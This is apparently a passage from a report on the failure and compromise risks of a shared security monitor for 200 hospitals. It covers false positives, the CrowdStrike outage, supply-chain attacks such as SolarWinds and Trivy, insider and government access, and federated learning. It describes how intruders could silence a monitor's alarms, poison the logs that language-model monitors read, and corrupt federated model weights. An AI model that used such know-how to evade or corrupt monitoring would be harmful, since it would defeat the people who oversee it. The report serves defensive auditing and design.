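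For one of the 200 hospitals, with 1,000 computers and five technicians, the same estimate means 100 hours of work for each technician. If only that hospital had the problem, it could borrow staff from the others or hire a contractor. When all 200 have it, they compete for the same contractors.

The signature was a fixed rule, so AI played no part in the incident. McAfee blamed a recent change in the environment where it tested new signatures. The company promised to reimburse customers for reasonable repair costs, but apparently not for lost business.

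### Google Search as a threat

On September 2, 2026, Microsoft Defender for Office 365 began blocking links to Google Search in emails and in Teams, Microsoft's messaging program. The fault was in Safe Links, a feature that checks a web address again each time someone clicks on it. Copying the link into a browser did not get around the block. The fault lasted seven hours and 24 minutes, from 2:53 to 10:17 UTC, according to the Microsoft notice reproduced in *MO1465962* (Born, 2026). It was night in the United States, but the working day in much of Asia and morning in Europe.

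The wrong verdict also triggered false alerts for the customers' own security staff. WinFuture's *Safe Link spinnt* (2026) describes a flood of them in the consoles where administrators watch for attacks. Staff who had just dismissed a long run of alerts about Google might well have missed or dismissed an alert about a real attack that began that morning.

Microsoft said only that "some users" were affected and published no customer count. TechSpot's *Microsoft Defender briefly decided Google Search was malware* infers from the notice's low severity label that the incident was fairly contained. That may be right, but nobody outside Microsoft can check. The repair was easier than in 2010 because Microsoft corrected the classification on its own servers, so no technician had to visit a computer.

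Microsoft blamed this fault on an "inaccurate security classification" but did not name what had made the classification, so it is unknown whether AI was the cause. Recent additions to Safe Links caused a similar run of false alerts in March 2023, according to TechSpot, and Microsoft ended the alerts by reversing those additions.

### When an AI model was the cause

Microsoft blamed an AI model for two faults in April 2025. Exchange Online, its email service for organizations, marked legitimate messages from Adobe as spam for just over two days. TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam* reports that the model misclassified the messages because they were too similar to real spam, especially when they contained links to Adobe's websites. The day after that fault ended, a machine-learning model began marking legitimate messages from Gmail as spam. By May 1,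 Microsoft had restored the previous version of the model, as BornCity's *Exchange Online* (2025) reports.

These failures were mild because people could still find the messages in a junk folder or quarantine, and administrators could write a rule to let them through. But an email filter that mistakes Adobe for one of its imitators makes the same kind of error as a monitor that mistakes a laboratory program for a data thief.

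An engineer can fix a bad signature by reading it, seeing that it matches the Windows system file svchost.exe, and rewriting it. A model's mistake has no single line to correct, so the quick remedy is to go back to an older model. That also discards what the newer model had learned about recent attacks, which makes the choice awkward if the supplier released that model in response to one.

### Piracy Shield

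Members of a commercial monitor can switch off automatic containment, but Italy's internet providers cannot opt out of Piracy Shield, a central blocking platform that the communications regulator, AGCOM, has run since February 2024 to stop illegal streams of live sports. Rights holders submit the domains and IP addresses of pirate streams, and every provider must block them within 30 minutes. People and companies make these accusations, not an AI system.

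In the platform's first month, it blocked an address belonging to Cloudflare, which delivers many customers' websites from shared addresses. Unrelated websites became unreachable in Italy for several hours. On October 19, 2024, it blocked a domain that Google Drive uses for downloads, and people across the country could not access their files that evening. In 2025, researchers at the University of Twente reported that the platform had blocked hundreds of legitimate websites.

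Two features of the platform made these mistakes worse. The short deadline left providers little time to question an entry, and a single address can serve thousands of websites, so blocking it because of one site can also block others that did nothing wrong. Similarly, a monitor that blocks a shared cloud server because one customer's program is malicious will cut off the server's other customers.

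### The CrowdStrike outage

The largest stoppage so far happened on July 19, 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers' Windows computers a faulty piece of detection content. The content crashed the computers without classifying anything as an attack.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how a monitor can halt legitimate work. The Content Interpreter, a component of the company's endpoint agent, compares activity on the computer with rules that arrive from the cloud. In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a new type of rule to detect attackers who abuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate. The definition listed 21 pieces of information for each rule to check, but the agent's code supplied only 20.

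For months this did no harm, because every rule had a wildcard in the 21st position. A wildcard matches any value, so the interpreter never read the missing one. On July 19, CrowdStrike released two more rules, and one of them required a specific value in the 21st position. The interpreter tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, and so read memory past the end of the list.

In an ordinary program, such an error usually closes the program. CrowdStrike's agent runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where the same error crashes the whole computer. The company put it there so that it could see everything and start before any malware did. Because the agent started so early, a crashed computer loaded it again when it restarted, and usually crashed again.

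CrowdStrike had tested the new type of rule several times. Its automated tests used 12 cases, all with a wildcard in the 21st position, and a stress test used a rule designed to match any value. The program that checks new content before release relied on the same faulty definition, under which the agent would supply 21 values. The first few rules then worked on customers' computers, which seemed to confirm the tests. All these checks missed the fault for nearly the same reason, so together they gave little more protection than a single check.

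CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. It was live from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* (2024). It crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which Microsoft put at less than 1% of all Windows computers. Computers that were off during those 78 minutes were unaffected, as were those running Apple or Linux systems.

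Withdrawing the file did not help most computers that had already crashed, because they could not stay on long enough to download the corrected version. A technician had to start each one in a special recovery mode and delete the file. If the disk was encrypted, the technician also needed a recovery key, which some organizations kept on servers that had crashed too. About 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows agents were back online by July 29, ten days after the update.

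CrowdStrike says the rules in question are separate from the AI models in its agent. But an AI-run monitor needs some way to send new detection content to its members quickly. CrowdStrike's fault was in that channel, so better AI verdicts would not have prevented it.

### What the outage cost

The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, about $5.4 billion in direct losses, excluding Microsoft. Health care companies lost about $1.9 billion of that. Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of the total. The estimate is modeled rather than drawn from the companies' accounts, and it leaves out smaller companies, governments and nearly everyone outside the United States. Delta Air Lines put its own loss at about $500 million after canceling some 7,000 flights.

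Hospitals lost access to patient records, research systems and remote patient monitoring. In the United Kingdom, the records system used by more than half of family doctors' practices went down.

A peer-reviewed study in *JAMA Network Open* in 2025 measured the effect of the CrowdStrike outage on American hospitals from outside, by checking which of their internet-connected services disappeared that day. At least 759 hospitals had disrupted services, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates*. The study found 1,098 disrupted services, of which 239 faced patients, 169 supported hospital operations and 58 served research.

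This method probably misses some disruptions and wrongly attributes others to CrowdStrike. It does not detect problems on computers that don't connect to the public internet, such as those at many nursing stations. It can also count unrelated faults, and Microsoft's Azure cloud service had an outage at about the same time. CrowdStrike rejected the study's methods. Even if a third of the disruptions had another cause, CrowdStrike would still have disrupted about 500 hospitals. The study did not measure whether any patient came to harm.

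The outage created work that continued after the computers came back. Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage* describes the aftermath at a large Massachusetts hospital group. On July 19, clinicians there had to record patient information on paper, a backup method that hospitals can practice in drills. Afterwards, the group had to rush to bring its electronic records up to date.

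### When the update stops the protection

A faulty update can also leave people working normally without the protection they think they have. In August 2026, a Defender update made full and quick scans on some computers crash a few seconds after starting. Windows Central's *Is Microsoft Defender crashing on your PC?* lists five faulty versions of the detection content and a later one that fixed the problem. Going back to an older version also worked. The fault may have come from Microsoft's attempt to block attacks on a newly disclosed weakness in Defender.

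Users found the problem and worked out the fix on Reddit. Microsoft had not commented when Windows Central published its article on August 19. Defender also checks files as people open them, so the computers may have kept some of their protection. The exact cause was still unknown, but AI does not appear to have been involved.

This was a fail-open fault. It did far less damage than the CrowdStrike outage but was much easier to overlook. A crash of 8.5 million computers is obvious within the hour. If scans stop at 200 hospitals, laboratory results still arrive as usual, so the first sign of the fault could be a successful attack.

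### Signs an auditor can look for

Most of these faults left traces before they did any damage, so the supplier's record of small mistakes is a good place to start. The auditor should ask for every wrong verdict of the past year that affected more than one member, with the number of computers it stopped, the time until the supplier noticed, and the time until the last computer worked again. If the supplier reports only an average precision, the auditor needs to know whether it counts verdicts or computers, since the laboratory mistake gives 99.7% by verdicts and about 8% by computers.

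The rate of small mistakes also gives a rough forecast of serious ones. Suppose a supplier makes five wrong verdicts a year that reach many members, and one program in 50 is essential to patient care. If the mistakes fall on programs at random, one will affect an essential program about every ten years. They may well not be random, because programs that manage other computers behave more like malware than a word processor does, so the auditor should check which programs the supplier has wrongly blocked before. Microsoft's email and link filters had at least four such incidents between March 2023 and early 2026. In the most recent, Exchange Online quarantined legitimate messages as phishing, and Expert Insights' *Microsoft Investigates Exchange Online Issue Causing False Phishing Alerts* reports that Microsoft again did not disclose how many customers were affected.

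The auditor should then compare the supplier's test computers with the computers its members own. 404 Tech Support (2010) reports an account of the McAfee fault from the company's chief executive and a visiting engineer. An employee with about 15 years at McAfee had changed the test environment to match that of a defense customer, and nobody changed it back. The tests then passed a signature that crashed Windows XP Service Pack 3. A log of changes to the test environment or a list of its Windows versions would have revealed the problem. The supplier of a shared monitor has no excuse for such a mismatch, because its telemetry records which versions its members run.

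None of CrowdStrike's tests before July 2024 could have exposed the missing value, because none of them made the agent use it. An auditor can find such gaps by asking the supplier to plant a known fault in a copy of its detection content and run the usual checks. If the checks approve the faulty copy, they would probably approve a real fault too. An auditor also needs to know whether any check loads the finished file on a real computer. CrowdStrike's final check before release compared the file with a written definition, and the definition was wrong.

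Some updates may skip the normal precautions. CrowdStrike's customers could delay new versions of the agent, and many did so to let others find the faults first. The setting did not apply to the rules that caused the outage, which went to everyone at once. CrowdStrike now releases these rules in stages and lets customers choose when they receive them. The auditor should list every kind of detection content a supplier sends, including new versions of AI models, and find out how many members receive each kind in the first hour. Any category that the supplier describes as "only configuration" or "only data" deserves particular attention, because CrowdStrike described its rules the same way.

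Another useful sign is a list of things the monitor may never block without human approval. Almost anyone writing such a list would have included Windows' own service program and Google Search. For a hospital, it should also include login servers, patient records, and laboratory and pharmacy programs. To test the list, the auditor can ask the supplier to submit a harmless copy of one of these programs, falsely labeled as malware, in a test environment and see whether the monitor isolates the computer.

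A hospital can test how quickly its staff could repair disabled computers. An auditor takes one computer off the network, disables it as a bad update would, and times a technician restoring it without help from the monitor. The technician should also have to find the recovery key, which should be kept on paper or on a system that does not run the monitor's agent. At 30 minutes per computer, five technicians would need 100 hours each to restore 1,000 computers, so the hospital should decide beforehand which 50 to restore first.

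To detect a silent loss of protection, someone has to watch for activity that stops. CrowdStrike counts the agents that connect and compares the total with that of a week earlier, and the two normally differ by about 1%. A supplier could do the same with completed scans, which would have exposed the August 2026 fault as a sudden fall across many members at once. A hospital can run its own check by testing a few computers every day with a harmless file that antivirus companies have agreed to treat as malware. If no alert arrives, someone should find out why before the end of the shift.

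## What an intruder could do from inside the monitor

The suppliers behind these stoppages were trying to end them as fast as they could. An intruder who took over a shared monitor could cause a stoppage on purpose and keep it going, or could quietly use the monitor to steal from the organizations it watches or hide attacks on them.

### Why a shared monitor is worth attacking

At each of the 200 hospitals, the monitor's agent has more power over a computer than the person using it. It can read almost any file, stop programs and cut the machine off from the network. It needs this power to deal with malware, but anyone who controls the monitor gets the same power over 200,000 computers without breaking into any of the hospitals.

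The computers also install the monitor's detection content automatically, and other security tools tend to let its traffic through. Ng (2026), in *How a Compromised eScan Update Enabled Multi‑Stage Malware and Blockchain C2*, notes that security products often unintentionally exempt widely deployed software from their checks. An intruder who abuses this trust is making what Birman and Schneider called a trust attack.

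Telemetry also shows each member's weaknesses, including which computers run outdated software, which accounts have administrators' rights and which alerts the night staff never answer. An ordinary intruder needs time to work this out for one hospital and risks setting off alarms, but the monitor already holds this information for all 200.

An intruder could steal telemetry, silence alarms, send malicious updates, or turn containment actions against the member hospitals. The hospitals would notice a mass isolation within minutes, but they might never detect the theft of telemetry.

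### Stolen telemetry

An intruder needs only read access to steal telemetry. A security company's records are a convenient source of information about the organizations it protects. When FireEye found intruders in its own network in 2020, it reported that they had mainly looked for information about certain government customers.

In November 2026, an intruder used an employee's account on GitHub, a site where companies store code, to take customer account data and source code from the password-manager company 1Password. Customers' password vaults were unaffected, according to The Hacker News' *1Password Hacked, Customer Data and Source Code Stolen in GitHub Account Breach* (2026). 1Password encrypts the vaults so that it cannot read them, and an intruder who copied them couldn't easily read them either. A shared monitor can't easily offer this protection, because it has to read telemetry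 to judge it.

Stolen telemetry may be useful to attackers for years. A hospital can change stolen passwords in a day or two, but changing the layout of its network or replacing its old scanners takes longer.

### Silenced alarms

The operator of a monitor decides which events it reports, and an intruder with the operator's powers could do the same. The hospitals would see no alerts, just as they would on a night without an attack. Sending a harmless test file every day would show whether the monitor had stopped working altogether, but not whether it was overlooking a single intruder.

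On January 20, 2026, customers of eScan, an antivirus product made by the Indian company MicroWorld Technologies, received a malicious update from one of the company's own regional update servers. Someone had gained access to the server, and the update was available for about two hours. It stopped the antivirus program from working as intended and blocked later updates, according to Help Net Security's *eScan AV supply chain compromise* (2026). Customers therefore lost both their protection and the usual way of getting a repair.

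The intruders had probably planned the attack for some time, because Ng found that their infrastructure dated from November 7, 2025, 74 days before the update went out. Nobody has established when they first entered the update server.

The attack was discovered within a day of the update's release. *Supply chain attack on eScan antivirus* (Kaspersky, 2026) reports that Kaspersky's products blocked the malware the same day, and that MicroWorld contained the incident on January 21 after the security company Morphisec informed it. MicroWorld says its own monitoring had already detected the problem. According to SecurityWeek (2026), MicroWorld also disputes Morphisec's account of the damage and says it found no evidence that the update downloaded further malware.

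Darktrace, the security company where Ng works, saw several of its customers' computers contact the attackers' servers that day. This supports part of Morphisec's account but doesn't prove that anything more was downloaded. Kaspersky, Morphisec and Darktrace all sell security products, so they benefit from the story. Still, organizations that also used one of those products had alarms that the intruders did not control.

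Monitors that use language models have a further weakness. As Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, the logs these models read include text that attackers helped to write.

### Malicious updates

The US government identified the SolarWinds intruders as Russia's foreign intelligence service. Up to 18,000 customers installed the tampered updates, which gave the intruders a hidden way in, but they exploited only about 100 companies and the nine federal agencies. They had been inside SolarWinds since at least September 2019, about 15 months before FireEye discovered the campaign.

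Criminals can now do something similar. Trivy is a free program from Aqua Security that scans software for known weaknesses. Many developers run it automatically whenever they build a program, and the system that runs it often holds passwords and keys. In late February 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP stole an access token from the Trivy project. The Trivy team disclosed the break-in on March 1 and replaced its credentials, but missed some. On March 19, the group used the remaining credentials to publish malicious versions of Trivy.

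The Trivy team contained the attack about three hours later, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). Three days after that, the intruders returned and published more malicious versions and some of Aqua's internal code. Aqua found no sign that they had reached its commercial product, which it builds separately and deliberately keeps behind the free version.

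The European Commission received a malicious version through its normal software updates during those three hours. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, reported that the intruders obtained a key to the Commission's cloud accounts the same day. The Commission's security center received its first alerts five days later, on March 24. By then, the intruders could reach data from websites belonging to up to 71 clients of the Commission's hosting service, including at least 29 other EU bodies. On March 28, a different criminal group published about 340 gigabytes of this data.

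The Commission's use of Trivy was enough to affect those 29 bodies, whether or not they used it themselves. The sports-data company Sportradar had a similar breach. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) reports that the stolen material included a list of 161 client organizations and 328 pairs of keys to Sportradar's platform.

The attack also spread to LiteLLM, a library that programs use to connect to AI models. LiteLLM's build system automatically installed the malicious version of the Trivy scanner, and the attackers then added malicious code to two versions of LiteLLM, which were available for only 40 minutes. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) cites an estimate by the security company CloudSEK that this exposed 2,500 organizations. CloudSEK reconstructed the figure from exposure data and says it needs independent verification.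 An AI-run monitor could easily depend on a library like LiteLLM, and a fault in a scanner its members had never heard of could then affect all of them.

By April, the incident-response company Mandiant knew of more than 1,000 online business systems affected by the wider campaign. *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* (Otto, 2026) reports that Australian police arrested two suspected members of the group in August. The stolen passwords and keys may still be used despite the arrests, and the FBI's *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026) warns that affiliated criminals are likely to use them long after the original break-in.

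The attack on cPGuard, a security program for Linux web-hosting servers, was faster still. On November 1, 2026, the attacker signed up for a free trial under a false name to study how the program communicated with its maker, OPSSHIELD. About ten hours after first probing the company's systems, the attacker used a stolen key to publish a false update. *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers* (Zorz, 2026) reports that about 2,950 customer servers installed the update over roughly the next 70 minutes and ran it with full administrator rights. The update collected passwords and keys and left a hidden way for the attacker to return. The attacker also took the contact details and scrambled passwords of about 7,900 customers from the billing server.

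OPSSHIELD detected the attack within 12 hours. It took the speed of the attack as a sign that attackers now use AI tools to study unfamiliar systems. It had not determined how the attacker got the key, and its logs did not record the request that gave the attacker control of the billing server.

The company repaired the servers by sending another update through the channel the attacker had just abused. It had little choice, but a hospital receiving such a repair would have to decide whether to trust an instruction that looked exactly like the malicious one.

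### Containment actions as sabotage

An intruder with the monitor's containment powers could isolate computers at all 200 hospitals at once. A hospital's other defenses might not respond, because isolating computers is one of the monitor's normal functions. If the intruder also prevented the monitor from releasing the computers, technicians would have to restore each one by hand, as they did after the CrowdStrike update.

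None of the five cases here involved containment commands, but the attack through Kaseya came close, because criminals used an administrative tool to stop its users from working. Kaseya sells VSA, a program that service firms use to manage small businesses' computers remotely. On July 2, 2021, the Friday before a US holiday weekend, a ransomware group called REvil exploited flaws in the VSA servers of about 60 of these firms and used the servers to encrypt computers at up to 1,500 of the firms' clients. Coop, a Swedish supermarket chain that was not itself a Kaseya customer, closed about 800 stores because its checkout systems stopped working.

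REvil did not need to break into Kaseya itself to attack users of its VSA software. Dutch security volunteers had reported a flaw in VSA to Kaseya in April, and the company was still working on repairs when REvil attacked. The victims noticed within hours because ransomware displays a ransom demand.

Kaseya switched off its cloud service for more than a week, although the attackers had apparently not reached it, and told other customers to shut down their own servers. N-able, which sells similar software, made the same choice on a smaller scale in November 2026. *N-able issues hotfix after researcher dumps PoCs in disclosure spat* (Jones, 2026) reports that the company briefly cut off access to its remote-management platform after an independent researcher warned of critical flaws. The 200 hospitals could therefore lose their monitor because of a credible warning alone, and they would need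 to know beforehand whether it fails open or closed.

### From a bad update to a break-in

News reports often give one number for an attack of this kind, which may count all the organizations that received the bad update or only those the attackers went on to exploit. The two counts can differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

| Attack | Received the bad update or were exposed to it | Known to have suffered harm | Time until discovery |
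|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Up to 18,000 customers | About 100 companies and nine federal agencies | About nine months after the first bad updates |
| Kaseya, 2021 | Up to 1,500 businesses, through about 60 service firms | Largely the same businesses | Hours |
| eScan, 2026 | Customers updating from one group of servers in a two-hour window | Disputed | A day at most |
| Trivy, 2026 | Thousands of automated build systems | More than 1,000 online business systems in the wider campaign | About three hours; five days at the Commission |
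| cPGuard, 2026 | About 2,950 servers | Data retrieved from at least 32 servers | Within 12 hours |

The cPGuard figure of 32 is an early minimum. The attacker's program gathered files on one of OPSSHIELD's own servers for later collection, and 32 is the number of files the attacker is known to have retrieved, each tied to one customer server, according to The Hacker News' *cPGuard Update Channel Hijacked to Backdoor Linux Servers and Collect Password Hashes* (2026). OPSSHIELD's *cPGuard security advisory* (2026) tells administrators that a log entry showing the bad update does not prove that the program ran, and that a server without the entry may still be unsafe.

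The number of organizations exposed measures what an intruder could have done. All 18,000 SolarWinds customers were exposed, but fewer were harmed because the intruders were spies who wanted to stay hidden, and each further break-in took work and raised the risk of discovery. A ransomware group has no reason to hold back, which is why almost all the organizations exposed in the Kaseya case were harmed. AI tools that automate break-ins could also let spies harm more of the organizations they expose. A regulator should therefore plan for the number exposed and use the number harmed to judge the damage from a particular attack.

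### Insiders and governments

The operator's own staff have much of the access an intruder wants. In 2019, the antivirus company Trend Micro found that an employee had sold data on about 68,000 customers. Scammers then phoned those customers, posing as the company's support staff. Trend Micro became suspicious in August but did not confirm that an insider was responsible until the end of October. In 2025, CrowdStrike dismissed an employee who had shared pictures of his screen with outsiders. The company said nobody had broken into its systems.

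Governments can also lawfully require an operator to hand over data, assist their intelligence work or cut off a customer. Since 2018, US law has allowed investigators with a valid legal order to demand data that American companies store abroad. China's intelligence law requires organizations to assist the state's intelligence work. Sanctions can lead an operator to cut off a customer. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended email and other services at Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned it. Microsoft restored the services about a week later, after Nayara went to court in Delhi.

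From 1970, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly and jointly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries, and arranged for many of the machines to use encryption they could break. The CIA's involvement lasted until 2018, and the full story became public in 2020.

The best-known public case is the one the United States made against Kaspersky. In September 2017, the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to remove the company's products. The next month, newspapers reported that Russian hackers had used Kaspersky's software to find secret National Security Agency files on an employee's home computer. Kaspersky said its software had uploaded the files in 2014 because it recognized malware in them, and that the company then deleted them without sharing them. It also said other malware on the computer could have given someone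 else access.

In June 2024, the Commerce Department banned sales of Kaspersky's software to new US customers from July and updates for existing ones from the end of September. It argued that Russia could compel the company to cooperate, and that the software's deep access to customers' computers could be used to steal data, install malware or withhold updates. Kaspersky replied that the decision reflected the geopolitical climate and theoretical concerns rather than an evaluation of its products. The company had already moved much of its data processing to Switzerland, opened centers where outsiders could inspect its code, and offered to let a trusted third party verify its products.

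The US government never published proof that Kaspersky had sent anyone a malicious update, as the company points out. But the department's argument was about what Kaspersky could be forced to do later, and inspecting today's code can't settle that. The argument also applies to many other suppliers, because they normally have deep access and are subject to a government's legal power. Members have to ask whether that government's interests conflict with their own, and whether its courts would stop an abuse. Hospitals in Ohio and Moscow could reasonably reach opposite conclusions about the same supplier.

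The ban also led to an unusual demonstration of what an update channel can do. In September 2024, Kaspersky's software removed itself from many American customers' computers and installed another company's antivirus program, UltraAV. Kaspersky had emailed customers about the change, but many were surprised to find a program they had not chosen.

### Twenty breaches or two

A shared monitor may still be safer, because a well-defended center may suffer fewer break-ins than many weakly defended members. If each of the 200 hospitals pays $50,000 a year, the center has $10 million to spend, while $50,000 would barely pay for a half-time security specialist at one hospital.

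Suppose each of 200 hospitals has a 10% chance of being broken into each year, and the center has a 1% chance. Break-ins at individual hospitals would then cause an average of 200 × 0.10 = 20 breaches a year. If a break-in at the center exposes all 200 hospitals, break-ins there would expose an average of 200 × 0.01 = 2 hospitals a year.

| | Average breaches a year | In a typical year | In the worst one year in a hundred |
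|---|---|---|---|
| 200 separate hospitals | 20 | 16 to 24 | About 30 or more |
| One center | 2 | 0 | 200 |

The center reduces the average number of breaches by 90%, to two a year, but they come as 200 at once, on average once a century. Over ten years, the chance of this is about 10%. The center has the lower average as long as it is harder to break into than a single hospital. Whether that is worth the risk of every hospital being breached at once depends on how much worse 200 simultaneous breaches are than 200 scattered ones.

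The comparison makes the center look too good, because it assumes that joining prevents all other break-ins. Criminals can still trick a nurse into revealing a password. If the monitor cuts each hospital's own risk from 10% to 4%, and the center adds its 1%, the average is about ten breaches a year, half the original number. The hospitals also still bear the full risk of a disaster that hits them all at once.

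The center's risk of a breach may also rise as it grows. Suppose a hospital faces two serious attempts a year, each with a 5% chance of success, for an annual risk of about 10%. If the center's defenses are ten times as good, each attempt on it has a 0.5% chance of success, and two attempts a year would give an annual risk of about 1%. But if its 200 members attract 20 attempts a year, the annual risk is again about 10%, and centralizing barely lowers the average member's risk.

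### What evidence bears on the probabilities

The hospitals' risk is easier to estimate because there are many hospitals. Hannah Neprash and colleagues counted 91 ransomware attacks on US health care providers in 2021, up from 43 in 2016 (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2022). The country has roughly 6,000 hospitals, so even if all 91 attacks had hit hospitals, the rate would be about 1.5% a year. The count misses attacks that nobody made public, and ransomware is only one kind of break-in, so it neither confirms nor rules out 10%. A group of hospitals could get a better figure from its own records and insurance claims.

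There are far fewer centers to count. The five attacks described here happened over about seven years. If 100 companies supplied software with this kind of access throughout that time, the rate would be five in 700 company-years, or 0.7% a year. That is close to the assumed 1%, but 100 is a guess, and with 50 companies the rate would double. The five are also the famous cases, so the true number of attacks is higher.

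In November 2026, at least three companies that sell security or remote-management products, including OPSSHIELD, 1Password and N-able, disclosed or were investigating break-ins. N-able was investigating a breach of its cloud systems when it fixed a critical flaw in its email-security product, but The Hacker News' *N-able Discloses Critical Mail Assure Vulnerability Found During Breach Investigation* (2026) reports that the flaw's role in the attack was unknown. Most break-ins of this kind do not reach every customer, so they are evidence of how often intruders get in but not of how often every member is harmed.

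A clean record is weak evidence that a monitoring center is secure, just as it is weak evidence that the center has no blind spots. A center with a 10% annual risk of a break-in has a 35% chance of going ten years without one. Some break-ins may also go undetected, as at SolarWinds, where intruders were inside for more than a year before they were discovered.

Tests by hired attackers are better evidence about a particular operator, especially if the attackers try to reach the systems that send updates and containment commands. But if they don't get in, that shows only that this team failed in the time it had.

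### Questions for the operator

A member can't estimate the operator's annual risk precisely, but it can find out what an intruder could do and how long the members would take to notice. Each of these questions is based on something that went wrong in a real case or could go wrong at the 200 hospitals.

| Question for the operator | Answer that should worry a member |
|---|---|
| How many people and programs can send an update or an isolation command to every member? | The operator does not know, or any engineer on duty can do it alone. |
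| What can our own staff do if your commands are harming us? | They can call the support line. |
| After your last leak of passwords or keys, how did you confirm that you had replaced them all? | "We replaced everything," with no inventory to check against. |
| Who watches your own systems for intruders? | The monitor watches itself, and nobody outside keeps a copy of the logs. |
| If an intruder took over your update channel, how would a repair reach us? | It would arrive as the next update. |
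| Which outside software do your build systems and AI models depend on, and does it update automatically? | The operator has no list, or everything installs the newest version at once. |
| Can a language model dismiss an alarm without any other check? | Yes, and the operator keeps no sample of dismissed alarms for people to review. |
| Which governments can demand our telemetry or order you to cut us off, and would you tell us? | "We comply with all applicable laws," with nothing about notice or about challenging an order. |
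| After a break-in, when would you tell us, and would you count everyone exposed? | Only members with confirmed harm would hear about it. |

The answers about keys and who may send commands depend on technical controls, such as protected signing keys and separated powers. Hospitals can learn something from a refusal to answer, although an operator may have good reasons not to publish details that would help an attacker. The operator can instead give those details to an independent auditor under a confidentiality agreement, and hospitals can make that audit a condition of joining. Hospitals should also ask for the right to leave and have their telemetry deleted, because an intruder could otherwise steal the records of a hospital that left years ago.

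## Limiting how far one fault can spread

Contracts and audits cannot guarantee that a shared monitor will never produce a wrong verdict, send a bad update or let an intruder in, but its builders can limit how many members each failure reaches. They first decide what data leaves each hospital, then who may act on the monitor's verdicts, and then how it sends updates back.

### What leaves the member

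An intruder in the central monitor can steal only the data that members have sent to it. Sending less data therefore reduces the damage from a break-in, but it also limits what the monitor can detect.

| What each hospital sends | What an intruder at the center could steal | What the monitor can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Raw telemetry | Detailed records of every hospital | Nothing is lost |
| Summaries, such as hourly counts | Patterns of activity | Answer questions that nobody thought of in advance |
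| Alerts only | Descriptions of suspected attacks | Add up signals too weak to raise an alert at any one hospital |
| Changes to a shared model | The model, and perhaps traces of the records behind it | Look up individual events or link them between hospitals |

Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), is trying two of these options. Five banks have begun pooling transaction data so that AI can find scam patterns that a single bank would miss, and a study of a shared detection system is due in 2027, according to PYMNTS's *Singapore Steps Up Use of AI to Combat Fraud* (2026). The banks train models on past transactions, including account numbers, in an environment that MAS provides, according to Singapore Law Watch's *MAS partners banking industry to tap AI*. In the older scheme, COSMIC, six major banks have shared information since April 2024, but only about customers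 who show signs of financial crime. Singapore Polytechnic's *Singapore Expands Financial Crime Information-Sharing Network* (2026) reports that COSMIC has helped banks find suspicious networks and close many accounts. A break-in at COSMIC would expose far fewer people than one at the pooled transaction data, but COSMIC can't reveal a scam in which every customer looks ordinary.

Banks can also disguise what they share. IT Finanzmagazin's *Föderierter Signalaustausch* (2026) describes a design in which each company keeps its data on a local node and sends signals to a shared hub under hashed identifiers. A hash is a code computed from, say, an account number. The same number always gives the same code, so the hub can match two reports about one account without receiving the number. If anyone could compute the code, someone with a graphics card could recover a ten-digit account number by trying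 all ten billion possibilities in seconds, so the companies need to include a secret key in the calculation and keep that key from the hub.

In *federated learning*, a central server sends each hospital a copy of the same model. Each hospital trains its copy on its own records, which stay at the hospital, and returns only the changed weights, the numbers that determine the model's outputs. The server averages the weights and sends the result back to the hospitals for another round of training.

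Swift, the cooperative that carries payment messages between more than 11,500 financial institutions, tested this method with 13 of them (Swift, 2025). The model was trained on ten million artificial transactions and was twice as effective at finding known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. Swift's announcement did not include a false-positive rate, so some of the gain could have come from flagging more legitimate transactions. Swift planned a second phase with real transactions.

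*Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (Roth, Tickoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller simulation of five artificial banks with 200,000 transactions each, of which about 0.5% to 0.6% were fraudulent. On the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, models trained at single banks averaged 0.643, the federated model scored 0.903, and a model trained on all the data in one place scored 0.925. Most of the gain came from types of fraud that a bank had never seen in its own data. This was partly because the simulation gave different types of fraud to different banks, whereas real banks' experiences overlap more.

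Security data may be harder to federate. *Developing a Transferable Federated Network Intrusion Detection System* (2025) tested whether a detector trained on one kind of network attack could recognize another. This worked for 13 pairs of attacks with central training but only 5 with federated training. Resampling the data to correct its imbalance raised the federated figure to 22. A hospital group could therefore lose much of the benefit of federating if it prepares each hospital's data poorly.

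A model's weights can still reveal something about the records used to train it. *Differential privacy* limits this by adding random noise during training. Apart from a small allowance for failure, it ensures that adding or removing one transaction changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is a number that sets the strength of the protection. That factor is about 2.7 for ε = 1 and about 22,000 for ε = 10, so the formal guarantee at ε = 10 is weak. Roth and colleagues found that, with longer training, F1 fell from 0.920 without this protection to 0.879 at ε = 10 and 0.791 at ε = 1.

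Federation protects against the theft of telemetry but not against a shared blind spot, because all 200 hospitals still run the same model. Federation also lets any member damage that model. Suppose one weight should be 0.5, and 199 hospitals report exactly that. An intruder at the last hospital can make the average −1 by reporting −299.5. The server can prevent this by using the median, which stays at 0.5, or by capping how far one hospital can move the result.

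Roth and colleagues assumed that every bank was honest. As a next step they suggest secure aggregation, in which the server sees only the combined total. This protects each bank's privacy from the server but makes a poisoned contribution harder to find. A builder can test both dangers with one volunteer hospital. The builder can plant invented patients in the hospital's records and hire an attacker to try to recover them from the weights. The hospital can then send false weights to see whether the server rejects them.

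### Who may act

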